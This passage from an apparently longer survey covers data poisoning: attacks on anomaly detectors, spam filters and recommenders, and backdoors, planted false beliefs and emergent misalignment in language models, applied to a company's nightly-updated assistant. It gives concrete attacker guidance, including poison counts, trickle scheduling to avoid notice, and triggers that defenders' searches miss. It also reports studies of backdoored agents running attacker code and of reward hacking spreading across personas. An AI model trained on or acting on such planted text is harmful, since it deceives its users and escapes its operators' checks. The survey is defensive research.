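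A median protects against poisoning only while the planted values are in the minority. That may be a safe assumption for a whole network's traffic, but an attacker could easily write more than half of what an assistant reads about one obscure supplier.

Other detectors may be less vulnerable to gradual poisoning. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reported better resistance in neural networks that keep training while they monitor industrial control systems for attacks.

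### Why forgetting helps the attacker

A simpler detector shows how much resistance to poisoning depends on whether a system keeps its old data. The detector represents each event, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space, and tracks the average of the points it has accepted, called the centre. It accepts a new point only if it lies within a fixed radius of the centre. To get a harmful point outside that radius accepted, an attacker has to move the centre towards it.

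The attacker does best by placing each point just inside the boundary, in the direction of the target. This puts the point one radius from the centre, the farthest it can be without being rejected.

If the detector started with n points and keeps them all, the first planted point moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of a radius. The second moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on, because each new point joins a larger crowd. After i planted points the total is

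1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≈ ln(1 + i/n).

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph worked out this case in 2006. To move the centre by D radii, the attacker needs about n(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the distance.

But a detector that never forgets adapts more and more slowly to real changes, so Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, asked what happens if it keeps only a fixed window of n points' worth of data. Each new point then has a weight of 1/n, however many came before it. Every planted point moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, and i of them move it by i/n. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs roughly these numbers:

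| Distance the centre moves | Planted points if the detector keeps everything | Planted points with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,400 | 5,000 |

The fixed-window formula is exact if the detector makes room for each new point by discarding a little of its current average, and it holds on average if the detector discards a random old point. Kloft and Laskov hoped that discarding the old point most similar to the new one would preserve more variety and slow the attacker. But in simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of planted points, and it moved even faster in data with many dimensions.

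All these figures assume that the attacker sends every new point. Genuine points pull the centre back, and the further it has moved, the harder they pull. If the attacker sends a share v of the points, the average movement at each step is

(v − (1 − v)D)/n,

which falls to zero when D = v/(1 − v). Moving the centre by 3 radii would therefore take 75% of the traffic. An attacker with 2%, the share in the small company's example, could move it by only 0.02 radii, even with unlimited time.

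This limit holds only while the detector accepts genuine points. As the centre moves, the detector rejects some of them, so fewer remain to pull the centre back towards normal. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a second safeguard. When false alarms exceed a set rate, the operator assumes an attack and restores the detector to a safe earlier state. If the permitted rate is low, the attacker can get little further than the original limit. Their experiments with recorded web requests and real software exploits supported the theory.

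Once an attack ends, however, discarding old data helps the operator. Suppose the centre has moved 3 radii and the operator then trains the detector on 1,000 genuine points. About 37% of the shift remains with the fixed window, but about 95% remains if the detector has kept everything, because the genuine points join some 20,000 others, most of them planted. An operator who keeps all the old data needs to be able to find the planted points and recompute the average without them.

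### Attempts to mislead Gmail

Spammers have also tried to poison filters outside the laboratory. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's anti-abuse work, describes advanced spammer groups reporting huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's classifier this way between late November 2017 and early 2018.

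These attackers corrupted the labels, which Nelson and colleagues' attackers didn't need to do. Bursztein doesn't say how far any of the attempts shifted the filter, so his account is better evidence of motive and persistence than of success. Still, the groups kept trying, so they probably expected to gain something.

He recommends limiting how much any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute to the training data, perhaps by giving each additional report from the same user less weight. Before releasing a new classifier, the operator should run it alongside the old one on the same traffic and require it to classify a curated set of attacks and normal content correctly. Per-user limits suit a service as large as Gmail better than a small company, where one enthusiastic employee might supply half the ratings.

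Nelson's dissertation also reproduces real emails that resemble dictionary or focused attacks. Some contain long runs of rare words, and at least one doesn't advertise anything. He calls the resemblance suspicious, but the emails alone can't show what their senders intended.

### What carries over to language models

The problem with correct labels also applies to AI assistants, because accurate text can distort what a language model learns. If a vendor sends the assistant a truthful press release every day, the assistant may start to recommend that vendor more often. Fact-checking would not catch this, so the operator has to check how much text each source contributes as well as whether it is true.

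The limit of v/(1 − v) probably doesn't apply to language models. The simple detector has only one centre, so moving it towards the attacker's target also moves it away from genuine traffic. Once it has moved by more than two radii, it rejects every point it originally accepted, which an owner would surely notice. A language model has billions of weights and can learn one false account number without getting noticeably worse at anything else. Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned student model even improved at its ordinary tasks.

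Genuine emails about holidays and office furniture do little to correct a false claim about a supplier. SpamBayes's scoring of rare words is a better guide to this kind of attack than the moving average, because those scores depend on how much genuine text mentions the same subject.

Kloft and Laskov's calculations about forgetting apply only loosely to a language model. Nightly training at a constant strength resembles a detector that keeps a fixed window of recent data, because the thousandth update can change the weights about as much as the first. Replaying old training data restores some of the memory. But nobody can calculate how far one email will move a language model, as Kloft and Laskov could for one data point and their detector. This uncertainty also hampers the attacker. Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker knows the detector's exact state, but a stranger who emails the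 small company can't see its adapter.

A poisoned language model is much harder to repair than a poisoned spam filter. The owner of a poisoned SpamBayes filter could look up the supplier's name, find its score of 0.83 and correct it, or search the training mail for the name and delete the attack emails. A language model has no table of word scores to correct, and searching its training data for the target's name may not find the poison. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that datasets with very overt references to the target worked worse than datasets produced by prompting a model, and concludes that the attack depends on more than words related to the target.

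## Lessons from attacks on recommender systems

Recommender systems choose the films, products and videos that a website shows each visitor. Like spam filters, they keep learning from what their users do. The usual attacker is a seller who wants the system to favour one product, much as a vendor might want the small company's assistant to favour the vendor's services.

The classic method is shilling, in which a seller opens fake accounts and gives each one a profile, a set of ratings or clicks meant to resemble a real person's. The system learns what people like only from profiles, so it trains on fake ones the same way as real ones.

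### Two fake profiles among ten readers

The nearest-neighbour method predicts a person's rating of an item from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, attacked a system that used this formula:

p = r̄ᵤ + Σ wᵥ(rᵥ − r̄ᵥ) / Σ wᵥ.

Here r̄ᵤ is the user's average rating, rᵥ is a neighbour's rating of the item, r̄ᵥ is that neighbour's average rating, and wᵥ is the similarity between the user's and the neighbour's ratings. The formula measures how far above or below their own averages the neighbours rated the item, and gives the most similar neighbours the most weight.

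Suppose ten readers rate books from 1 to 5, and a site has to recommend either book E or book T to Ana. For each book, the site uses the ratings of the three readers most similar to Ana who have rated it, and ignores anyone with opposite tastes.

| Reader | A | B | C | D | E | T | Similarity to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? | ? | |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 1.00 |
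| Cara | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | – | 2 | 0.90 |
| Dev | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | – | 2 | 0.80 |
| Finn | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | – | 1.00 |
| Gita | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | – | 0.90 |
| Hugo | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 0.80 |
| Ines | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – | 5 | −1.00 |
| Jack | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | – | −0.80 |
| Kim | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | – | 4 | −0.90 |
| *Fake 1* | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | 5 | 1.00 |
| *Fake 2* | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | – | 5 | 0.95 |

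Without the fakes, the site predicts Ana's rating of T from Ben, Cara and Dev. Ben rated T at his own average, and the other two rated it 0.8 below theirs, so the prediction is 3 − (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8)/2.7, or 2.5. The same calculation for E, using Finn, Gita and Hugo, gives 3.56, so the site recommends E.

The two fakes then push Cara and Dev out of the three nearest neighbours. Each fake rated T 1.6 above its own average, so the prediction for T rises to 4.06 and the site recommends T instead. The book's overall average rises only from 3.2 to 3.7. Jack sees no change, because the fakes don't resemble him.

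Many later systems use matrix factorisation, which gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If Ana's list is (1, 2) and a book's is (0.5, 2), the prediction is 0.5 + 4 = 4.5. Training adjusts all the lists to minimise

Σ (rᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ)²,

summed over every recorded rating, plus a small penalty for large numbers. Here uᵢ is user i's list and vⱼ is item j's. A fake account gets a list of its own, which affects nobody else. But its ratings also pull on the items' lists, which every user shares.

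### Promoting one item while disturbing little else

Lam and Riedl used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 people on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts to this data to promote 22 films. The more effective fake accounts rated each of the other films close to its public average.

Adding 100 of these fake users, 1.3% of the number of real users, raised the average number of chosen films in a user's top 40 from 0.57 to about 11. But the system's average prediction error, which an operator would normally watch, rose by no more than 0.023 points on the five-point scale in any of the attacks. Films with few ratings were the easiest to promote.

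A system that compared items instead of users was much harder to manipulate. Even after the strongest attack, a top 40 contained, on average, fewer than one of the 22 films. One attack meant to bury the films made this system recommend them more than three times as often, so attackers can't always predict the effect of an attack. Lam and Riedl's fake users were also crude, since each rated every film on the site, which an operator could easily have spotted.

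Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, made the fakes less conspicuous. They worked with 20 million MovieLens ratings and assumed an attacker who knew the algorithm, its settings and all the data. Their attacker maximises

μ₁ × (change in all predictions) + μ₂ × (predicted ratings of the target).

A positive μ₁ rewards general damage, while a negative μ₁ penalises it and produces a "light trace", in which the target item rises but other recommendations stay close to normal.

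In one study, the most damaging fake profiles chose films at random, and a standard statistical test could tell them from real users. A second kind imitated how real people rate films. It was slightly less effective, but the same test didn't detect it. An operator who relied on that test would have missed the attack, though a different test might have caught it.

Deep-learning recommenders are vulnerable too. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) added fake users numbering 0.5% to 5% of the real ones. On data from the music site Last.fm, adding 5% fake users raised the share of users who saw a randomly chosen artist in their top ten recommendations from 0.24% to 2.43%.

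That is a tenfold increase, but the dataset had only 701 users, so the attacker created about 35 fake accounts to reach about 15 more people. Choosing the fake accounts' other artists at random worked nearly as well, reaching 2.16% of users. The optimised attack had a clearer advantage with obscure films on a small MovieLens dataset, where it reached 2.06% of users, compared with 0.33% for the best older attack.

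### Fake co-visits and recommenders built on language models

Some sites count how often people view one item right after another, and recommend the second item to anyone who has just viewed the first. An attacker can make such a site recommend a target item by repeatedly visiting a popular item and then the target. Yang, Gong and Cai described these fake co-visits in 2017, and later researchers adapted the idea to recommenders that work quite differently.

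*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) attacks recommenders built on a small language model with 1.5 billion weights. The model reads a customer's history as a sequence of item codes and writes the code of the next item, much as an assistant predicts the next token. The attacker wants to plant a backdoor that makes the model recommend a target item only after a customer has viewed a certain popular product, which serves as the trigger.

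Pairing the target with the trigger mattered far more than how often the target appeared. In one test on Amazon's industrial products, planted histories made up 1% of the training data. The test measured how often the target reached the top ten for histories containing the trigger. That share rose by 0.1 percentage points when the planted histories ended in the target but left out the trigger, and by 43.3 points when the trigger came just before the target.

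With better-chosen histories, 0.5% was enough for a rise of 36.7 points, compared with 16.0 for an adapted version of the fake co-visit attack. In one case, after a customer viewed a digital caliper, the poisoned model's first suggestion was a particular metal clamp that was not in the clean model's top 50.

Recommendations for customers who hadn't just viewed a trigger stayed about as good on two of the three datasets and got slightly worse on the third. These were simulations on public data, and the attacker could query the recommender before planting anything. The percentages cover only histories that end in the trigger, so they can't be compared directly with Huang and colleagues' figures.

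A vendor's planted emails might likewise change the small company's assistant only when someone asks about replacing a certain rival's product.

### Fakes that detectors miss

Most detectors learn from examples of fake profiles or use rules about what fakes look like. *SemanticShield* (2025) argues that existing methods wrongly flag too many real users and rely on assumptions about fakes that may not hold for new attacks. It proposes using a language model to judge whether the items a user chooses make sense together.

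*Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) measured how badly a detector can fail when the attack changes. It scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real user. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The paper's detectors scored between 0.936 and 1 against computer-generated profiles.

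They then copied real users' profiles and added one to three target items to each. On MovieLens data, the score fell to about 0.5. The detectors used a recommender's internal summary of each user, which placed each copy very close to the original. No detector can separate two profiles that look the same in the summary it uses. The detectors failed only partly on a dataset of musical instruments, and less still on one of DVDs.

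A much simpler check worked on the same copies. For each profile, the researchers found the other profile that shared the largest proportion of its items. A fake that copies 50 films and adds 2 shares 50 of its 52 films, or 96%, with its original, which is unusual for two real people. This check scored 0.92 to 0.97, but it would still have flagged many real users along with the fakes, which were only about 5% of the profiles in the MovieLens test.

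Other established detection methods also perform poorly against newer attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested a standard detector of fake accounts, set to wrongly flag 1% of real users. It caught between 0% and 1.2% of their fakes, about as many as random flagging would catch. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports that its attack was harder to detect when fakes made up 0.05% of the data rather than 0.1%. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) use AI agents to run the fake accounts as a coordinated group that changes its behaviour when the site seems to be suppressing it.

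### Polluting one person's history

Fake accounts on a shared recommender affect what all its users see. In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues changed what one chosen person saw, which makes their work the closest precedent for poisoning a personal model. They called this method a pollution attack and tested it on YouTube, Google and Amazon.

When the person visited a web page the attacker controlled, hidden code on the page made the person's browser send requests to the service, which recorded them as the person's own views or searches. The attacker didn't need a password or a flaw in the browser. The services accepted such requests partly to learn from what people did on other websites.

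| Test | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: promote a channel on new accounts | 100 of 100 channels | 100% |
| YouTube: promote one channel to real users | 14 of 22 people | 64% |
| Google, recent searches: raise a site already on the first page of results | 371 of 846 | 44% |
| Google, recent searches: bring a site onto the first page | 358 of 1,290 | 28% |
| Google, long-term history: raise a site already on the first page | 851 of 4,959 | 17% |
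| Google, long-term history: bring a site onto the first page | 80 of 11,020 | 0.7% |
| Amazon: promote a best-selling product | 3,200 products tried | about 78% |

On YouTube, the researchers got the target channel recommended to a person by adding selected videos to that person's viewing history. On new accounts, the target videos filled both personalised places in the list of suggestions beside each of 114 test videos. The researchers could also promote an unknown video. They uploaded two of their own and had volunteers watch one after the other, and YouTube linked the two after fewer than 70 views of each.

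The attack worked less well on the real accounts of 22 volunteers, who had long viewing histories. It counted as a success if a target video appeared during all three of the videos a volunteer then watched. Among the ten volunteers who let the researchers study their accounts, longer histories generally gave more protection, but one account with almost 3,500 past viewings still showed a target video almost 80% of the time. These results cover only ten accounts and one promoted channel, so they are weak evidence of how much a long history helps.

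If personal models behave similarly, a new customer's assistant is most at risk in its first weeks, when it has little genuine data about the customer. An operator could reasonably apply stricter rules during that period.

Google personalized results based partly on a person's last few searches and partly on their whole search history, and the Google tests measured short-term and lasting effects separately. Planting one to three search terms among the recent searches worked fairly often, but the effect ended after four more searches or ten minutes, whichever came first.

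To change the long-term profile, the researchers planted 25 terms and counted a success only if the site kept its higher place through 20 unrelated searches. These attacks succeeded less often than the short-term ones, but the effect usually lasted. Of 100 sites promoted this way, 72 were still promoted after 60 further searches. The 17% in the table is somewhat inflated because the researchers tried up to 25 sets of terms for each site and kept the best. When they repeated successful attacks on ten volunteers' accounts, 97% of the short-term ones and 78% of the long-term ones still worked.

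Amazon's recommendations relied on recent activity stored in the browser, so the attacker could replace the person's latest search. The success rate was only 5% for gift cards, where Amazon favoured its own cards. The attack also worked less well on obscure products, which had few links to other products.

*Your Online Interests*, a study of the same kind of attack on targeted advertising, found a similar gap between specific and general effects. A website owner could influence up to 74% of all the advertisements shown by exploiting those based on sites people had visited, but at most 12% by exploiting those based on their broader interests. Fraudulent website owners could raise their revenue by as much as 33% on average.

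Xing and colleagues pointed out that the services could block their particular attacks quite easily. A site can require each request to include a token that the site issued, which hidden code on another website wouldn't have, but it then loses genuine information about what people do elsewhere. YouTube could have ignored any report that someone had watched a long video if it arrived seconds after the video started.

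The operator of an assistant faces a similar choice. It can train only on actions its own software recorded the user taking, or learn from more sources and accept that some actions attributed to the user may be forged. The "Summarize with AI" buttons exploit the same weakness, although the user has to click them.

Huang and colleagues distinguish pollution from data poisoning because pollution changes one person's history after the shared recommender has finished training. This distinction disappears for a personal model because that person's history is its training data.

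### Defending a model that has only one user

The overlap check worked because Swarup and colleagues could compare each profile with those of other users. The small company's assistant has only that company's data. If a new vendor's newsletters start arriving in March, the operator can't check other companies' inboxes to see whether this is normal. The operator can compare March with February, but a difference may only mean that the company changed suppliers, and a patient attacker can make the change look gradual.

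A provider with a thousand personal models could regain some ability to compare customers by checking whether the same unusual text has reached many of them. That might catch a mass campaign like the buttons, but not an email written for one company. Customers also may not want the provider to compare their mail.

Overall quality scores can miss a targeted attack. Lam and Riedl's attack hardly changed the average error, and Zhang and colleagues' attack left most ordinary recommendations intact. An attacker who only changes which supplier an assistant suggests may go unnoticed, although one who makes it worse at everything will soon attract attention. The operator therefore has to track the assistant's actual recommendations, especially on subjects where someone would profit from changing them.

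The lack of a crowd also makes the attack harder. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the attacker queries the recommender to choose what to plant, and in Nguyen and colleagues' study, agents watch the recommendations that their fake accounts receive. A stranger who emails the small company can't open a test account on its assistant. But the assistant's replies could show an attacker whether the planted text is working, so the company should be careful about letting it answer outsiders' emails by itself.

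## Estimating how much planted text changes a language model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents were enough to put a backdoor in every language model they trained. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For simple backdoors, at least, the number of planted documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share, which would make large models harder to poison.

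The attacker who gets five items a day into the small company's nightly update reaches 250 items on day 50. Whether the planted text has any effect that day depends on what the attacker is trying to plant and how closely the company's update resembles the experiments.

### The 250-document experiments

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models in four sizes. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for using computation efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran each set-up three times.

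Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's writing with and without the trigger. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it rises as text becomes less predictable. At an increase of 50, the text was visibly garbled. The increase passed 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

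The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attacker targeting the small company supplies 2% of each night's batch, a share 12,500 times as large.

Souly and colleagues also planted a subtler behaviour, a switch from English to German after the trigger. They resumed the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the poison from 0.1% to 5% of the data. Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on. The model needed more of them, however, when the researchers put many in the same batch, the group of texts used for a single adjustment of the weights. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. If so, sending five items a night for 50 nights would work better than sending 250 in one night, and it would also be less conspicuous.

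### Fewer samples in fine-tuning

A nightly update is a form of fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues are closer to the small company's case. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model that already refused harmful requests, to comply with such requests when they ended with the trigger. Each poisoned sample paired a harmful request containing the trigger with a harmful answer. The dataset also contained an equal number of samples that paired a harmful request without the trigger with a refusal, and between about 1,000 and 100,000 harmless samples.

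They then searched for a simple formula that fitted the results and arrived at

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the total number of samples and β is the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, and n stops making much difference. The formula gives these rates:

| Poisoned samples | 1,000 samples in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
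| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Clean data dilutes the effect of a very small number of planted samples, but by 50 samples, a hundredfold increase in clean data hardly matters. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the table shows the general pattern but shouldn't be used to predict results for another model.

They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to switch to German. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. The small company's attacker would have planted that many between day 10 and day 18.

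### Later results, including one that needed far more

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) supports the view that a simple backdoor needs few poisoned examples. It reports that 25 examples gave a 100% success rate in an adapter for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, and an average of 71% on a Llama model of about the same size. The backdoor took full effect in two of the three Llama runs and fell well short in the third, although the runs differed only in their random starting conditions. The same number of poisoned examples might therefore fail in one update and succeed in the next.

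In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, so defenders had no odd phrase to search for. With 90 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a very different result for a harder target, which was making a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, 100 billion tokens of web text, and then trained the model on clean data to work as an agent. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

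With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish, a planted string of rare characters set off the attack on only 1.4% of prompts. With about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training text, it did so on 20% of prompts in a comparable run. The low-dose figures are noisy. Each comes from one training run, and the attack worked less often with roughly 50,000 documents than with 2,500. But they show that even if one behaviour takes a near-constant number of poisoned documents, other behaviours may take a different number. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, made a similar point when it described that study's backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes.

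### Why 250 doesn't transfer directly to a nightly update

Several differences favour the attacker. Fine-tuning took fewer poisoned samples than pretraining, and a higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment move the weights further, can lower the number again. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning-rate setting for GPT-3.5 from 1 to 16, the number of poisoned samples needed for an 80% success rate fell from 90 to 20. An operator who wants the assistant to learn the day's news overnight has a reason to choose a high rate.

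The company's pipeline may also multiply the attacker's text. If it generates ten question-and-answer pairs from each item, 250 planted items become 2,500 training examples before any replay.

On the other hand, Souly and colleagues wrote the poisoned training examples themselves, including the model's answers. A stranger who sends an email controls neither the assistant's reply nor how the email is formatted for training. Masking keeps the stranger's words out of the loss, and rewriting each email will often remove an odd trigger phrase. Behavior that is useful to an attacker is also harder to teach than gibberish. Any gibberish will do, but a fraudster needs the assistant to give one particular account number and otherwise work well enough that nobody investigates.

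Ordinary training beforehand also seems to protect a model. In the Llama experiments, 20 poisoned samples could plant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, after the model had trained on harmless data. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for the difference. It resembles the partial protection that the YouTube accounts got from long viewing histories, and it is another reason to be strict in an assistant's first weeks.

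Using a smaller adapter limits the effect of planted text less than one might hope. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts with LoRA adapters of rank 64 and rank 1. After one pass through 40,000 documents, the rank-1 adapter had learned much less than the rank-64 adapter, but after ten passes it had learned the facts well. A small adapter therefore slows the attacker, but it also slows the company's legitimate learning. If the company makes up for that with more passes, the model learns the planted text better too.

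### False beliefs

Many attackers would have no use for a trigger. The fraudster wants the assistant to give the wrong account number to anyone who asks about the supplier, and a vendor wants it to treat a rival's product as faulty.

Slocum and colleagues studied how to plant beliefs of this kind, aiming to use the technique for AI safety. They had a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that took a false claim for granted, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They used this method, called synthetic-document fine-tuning, for 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

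A model that repeats a false statement is less dangerous than one that acts on it, so the researchers tested whether each planted fact affected the model's other work and withstood challenges. They gave the model tasks where the fact mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Except for the most absurd facts, the planted beliefs mostly survived these tests, and the trained models often argued back. Giving another model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason before answering made almost no difference.

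It was much easier to argue models out of facts supplied only in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen these beliefs by training models to adopt whatever facts a prompt lists. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the beliefs still resisted argument less well than those trained into the weights with 10,000 documents per fact. Staff who suspect that the assistant has a fact wrong might therefore talk it out of a claim it has only read in a note, but fail once it has trained on that claim.

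Inspecting the model's internal activity may not reveal the false facts a fraudster would choose to plant. Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to separate true statements from false ones. Even probes designed to catch planted facts missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five dated before. A false change to a supplier's bank details is the same kind of fact, since it is plausible and nothing in the original training data contradicts it.

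Planting false beliefs took much more text than planting a backdoor. The researchers tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and the false beliefs usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000. At about 500 tokens per document, that is 1 million to 5 million tokens. At 5,000 tokens a day, the small company's attacker would reach 1 million on day 200 and 5 million on day 1,000.

A real attack on the company might need less. Slocum and colleagues found that, for the more plausible facts, they could repeat far fewer distinct documents with little loss of effectiveness. They could also predict success fairly well from the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training. The model's original knowledge contains little that contradicts an invented account number, though genuine invoices in the company's own data may contradict it.

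Their other comparisons bear on choices that an operator controls:

- Citing well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference to how well the model learned a fact. An operator can't rely on the model to discount a claim because the email came from a nobody.
- When the researchers planted facts through sample conversations instead of documents, training on both sides of the conversation worked as well as documents did. Masking the user's side weakened the effect, which supports masking text from outsiders.
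- Paraphrases of one text taught the model to give the false answer when asked directly. Varied documents were much better at making it apply the fact to related problems. A vendor who resends the same newsletter is therefore less of a threat than one who writes about the same claim in many settings.
- Without the ordinary web pages and a masked tag at the start of each document, the model tended to bring up the planted fact in answer to unrelated questions. The attacker on the small company gets some of this camouflage free, from the 245 genuine items in each night's batch.

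### Text that denies a claim

Staff who spot the fraudulent email will probably warn each other about it, and the warning may then enter training. Suppose the office manager writes, "It is not true that the supplier's account ends in 4471." Next-token training makes "4471" more probable after the words "the supplier's account ends in", which also begin the false statement. If the model fails to connect the number with the "not true" several words earlier, it learns the false claim from the warning. Branwen lists this weakness as negation neglect.

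The finding about institutions makes this more believable, because there too the words around a claim had little effect on what the model learned. The evidence is only indirect, since the documents Slocum and colleagues used all affirmed the false fact, and a capable model may well handle an explicit denial better than it handles a doubtful source.

An operator can use a spare copy of the assistant to test whether training on warnings about false information teaches the assistant to repeat it. The operator trains one adapter on 50 warnings about an invented account number, a second on 50 statements that the number is correct, and a third on neither, then asks all three for the account number. If the first answers more like the second than the third, the warnings are teaching the assistant the invented number. Until someone has run this test, it would be sensible to keep fraud reports and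 forwarded phishing emails out of training, and to write corrections that give only the right number.

### Changes of character

Training on one narrow kind of text can also change how a model behaves on subjects the text never mentions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model became misaligned across a range of prompts unrelated to programming, meaning that it acted against its users' interests or its developer's intentions.

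Researchers still debate why this happens. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that training on the insecure code weakens the good behaviour that earlier training had added. To test this, the researchers compared three versions of a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights: one before it learned to follow instructions, one after, and one further trained on insecure code. If they are right, a poisoner could make an assistant misbehave by weakening its existing good behaviour, without having to teach it a bad character.

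Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the spread follows a fairly regular pattern. Let p be the rate at which a model shows the trained behaviour on the subject it trained on, and q the rate on other subjects. Across many training settings, the two rates roughly fitted

Φ⁻¹(q) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ (the probit) converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With the made-up values a = −1 and b = 1, a model that shows the behaviour 50% of the time on the trained subject would show it 16% of the time elsewhere. A model at 84% on the trained subject would be at 50% elsewhere. Qwen and Llama models of different sizes fell on roughly the same line.

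Lowering the learning rate or stopping training early mostly moved a model down the line. It behaved better elsewhere chiefly because it had learned less of everything. Training only the later layers, those nearest the output, could make the line less steep for unsafe behaviour. With b = 0.5 in the invented example, the model at 84% would show the behaviour elsewhere 31% of the time instead of 50%. An operator could do this by attaching adapters only to later layers, but the model would still learn the narrow lesson, so a planted preference for one supplier would survive.

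The persona in which a model is trained also affects how widely bad behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers assigned a model a persona, such as a playful mentor, and trained it on bad behaviour in that role. To bring the role closer to the model's usual self, they first trained some copies on 8,000 pieces of web text to respond in the role as they normally would. The bad behaviour then spread more widely in all nine set-ups. For reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), the measure of how confined the behaviour was to the role fell from 18.5 points to about zero for the mentor, and from 34.6 to 2.0 for a persona called Competitor.

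This is a problem for personal models, which may train every night in the same voice they use with their users. Branwen's guardian angel would be an extreme case because it has a single persona that never stops learning. Training on incoming documents under a distinctive label, in a voice unlike the assistant's own, might keep bad lessons from spreading to the assistant's usual behavior, but it might also keep useful ones from spreading.

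Planted text is hard for a defender to find when no single item looks wrong. Flawed code comes close to this, because few readers would notice the flaw. An inductive backdoor would be even harder to find, because the model would infer the trigger from a pattern in its training data, even though the data never included the trigger itself. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* includes a mild version, in which one of the triggers was any file path containing a certain company's name. The largest model produced the attacker's command on 92.0% of prompts with paths that were not in its training data, and on 92.2% of prompts with paths that were. Searching the small company's training data for the exact input that sets off a backdoor could therefore find nothing.

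### Triggered actions by agents

A person has a chance to notice a wrong answer, but an agent that runs commands may do damage before anyone looks. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security article from November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of its contributors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study from the same month.

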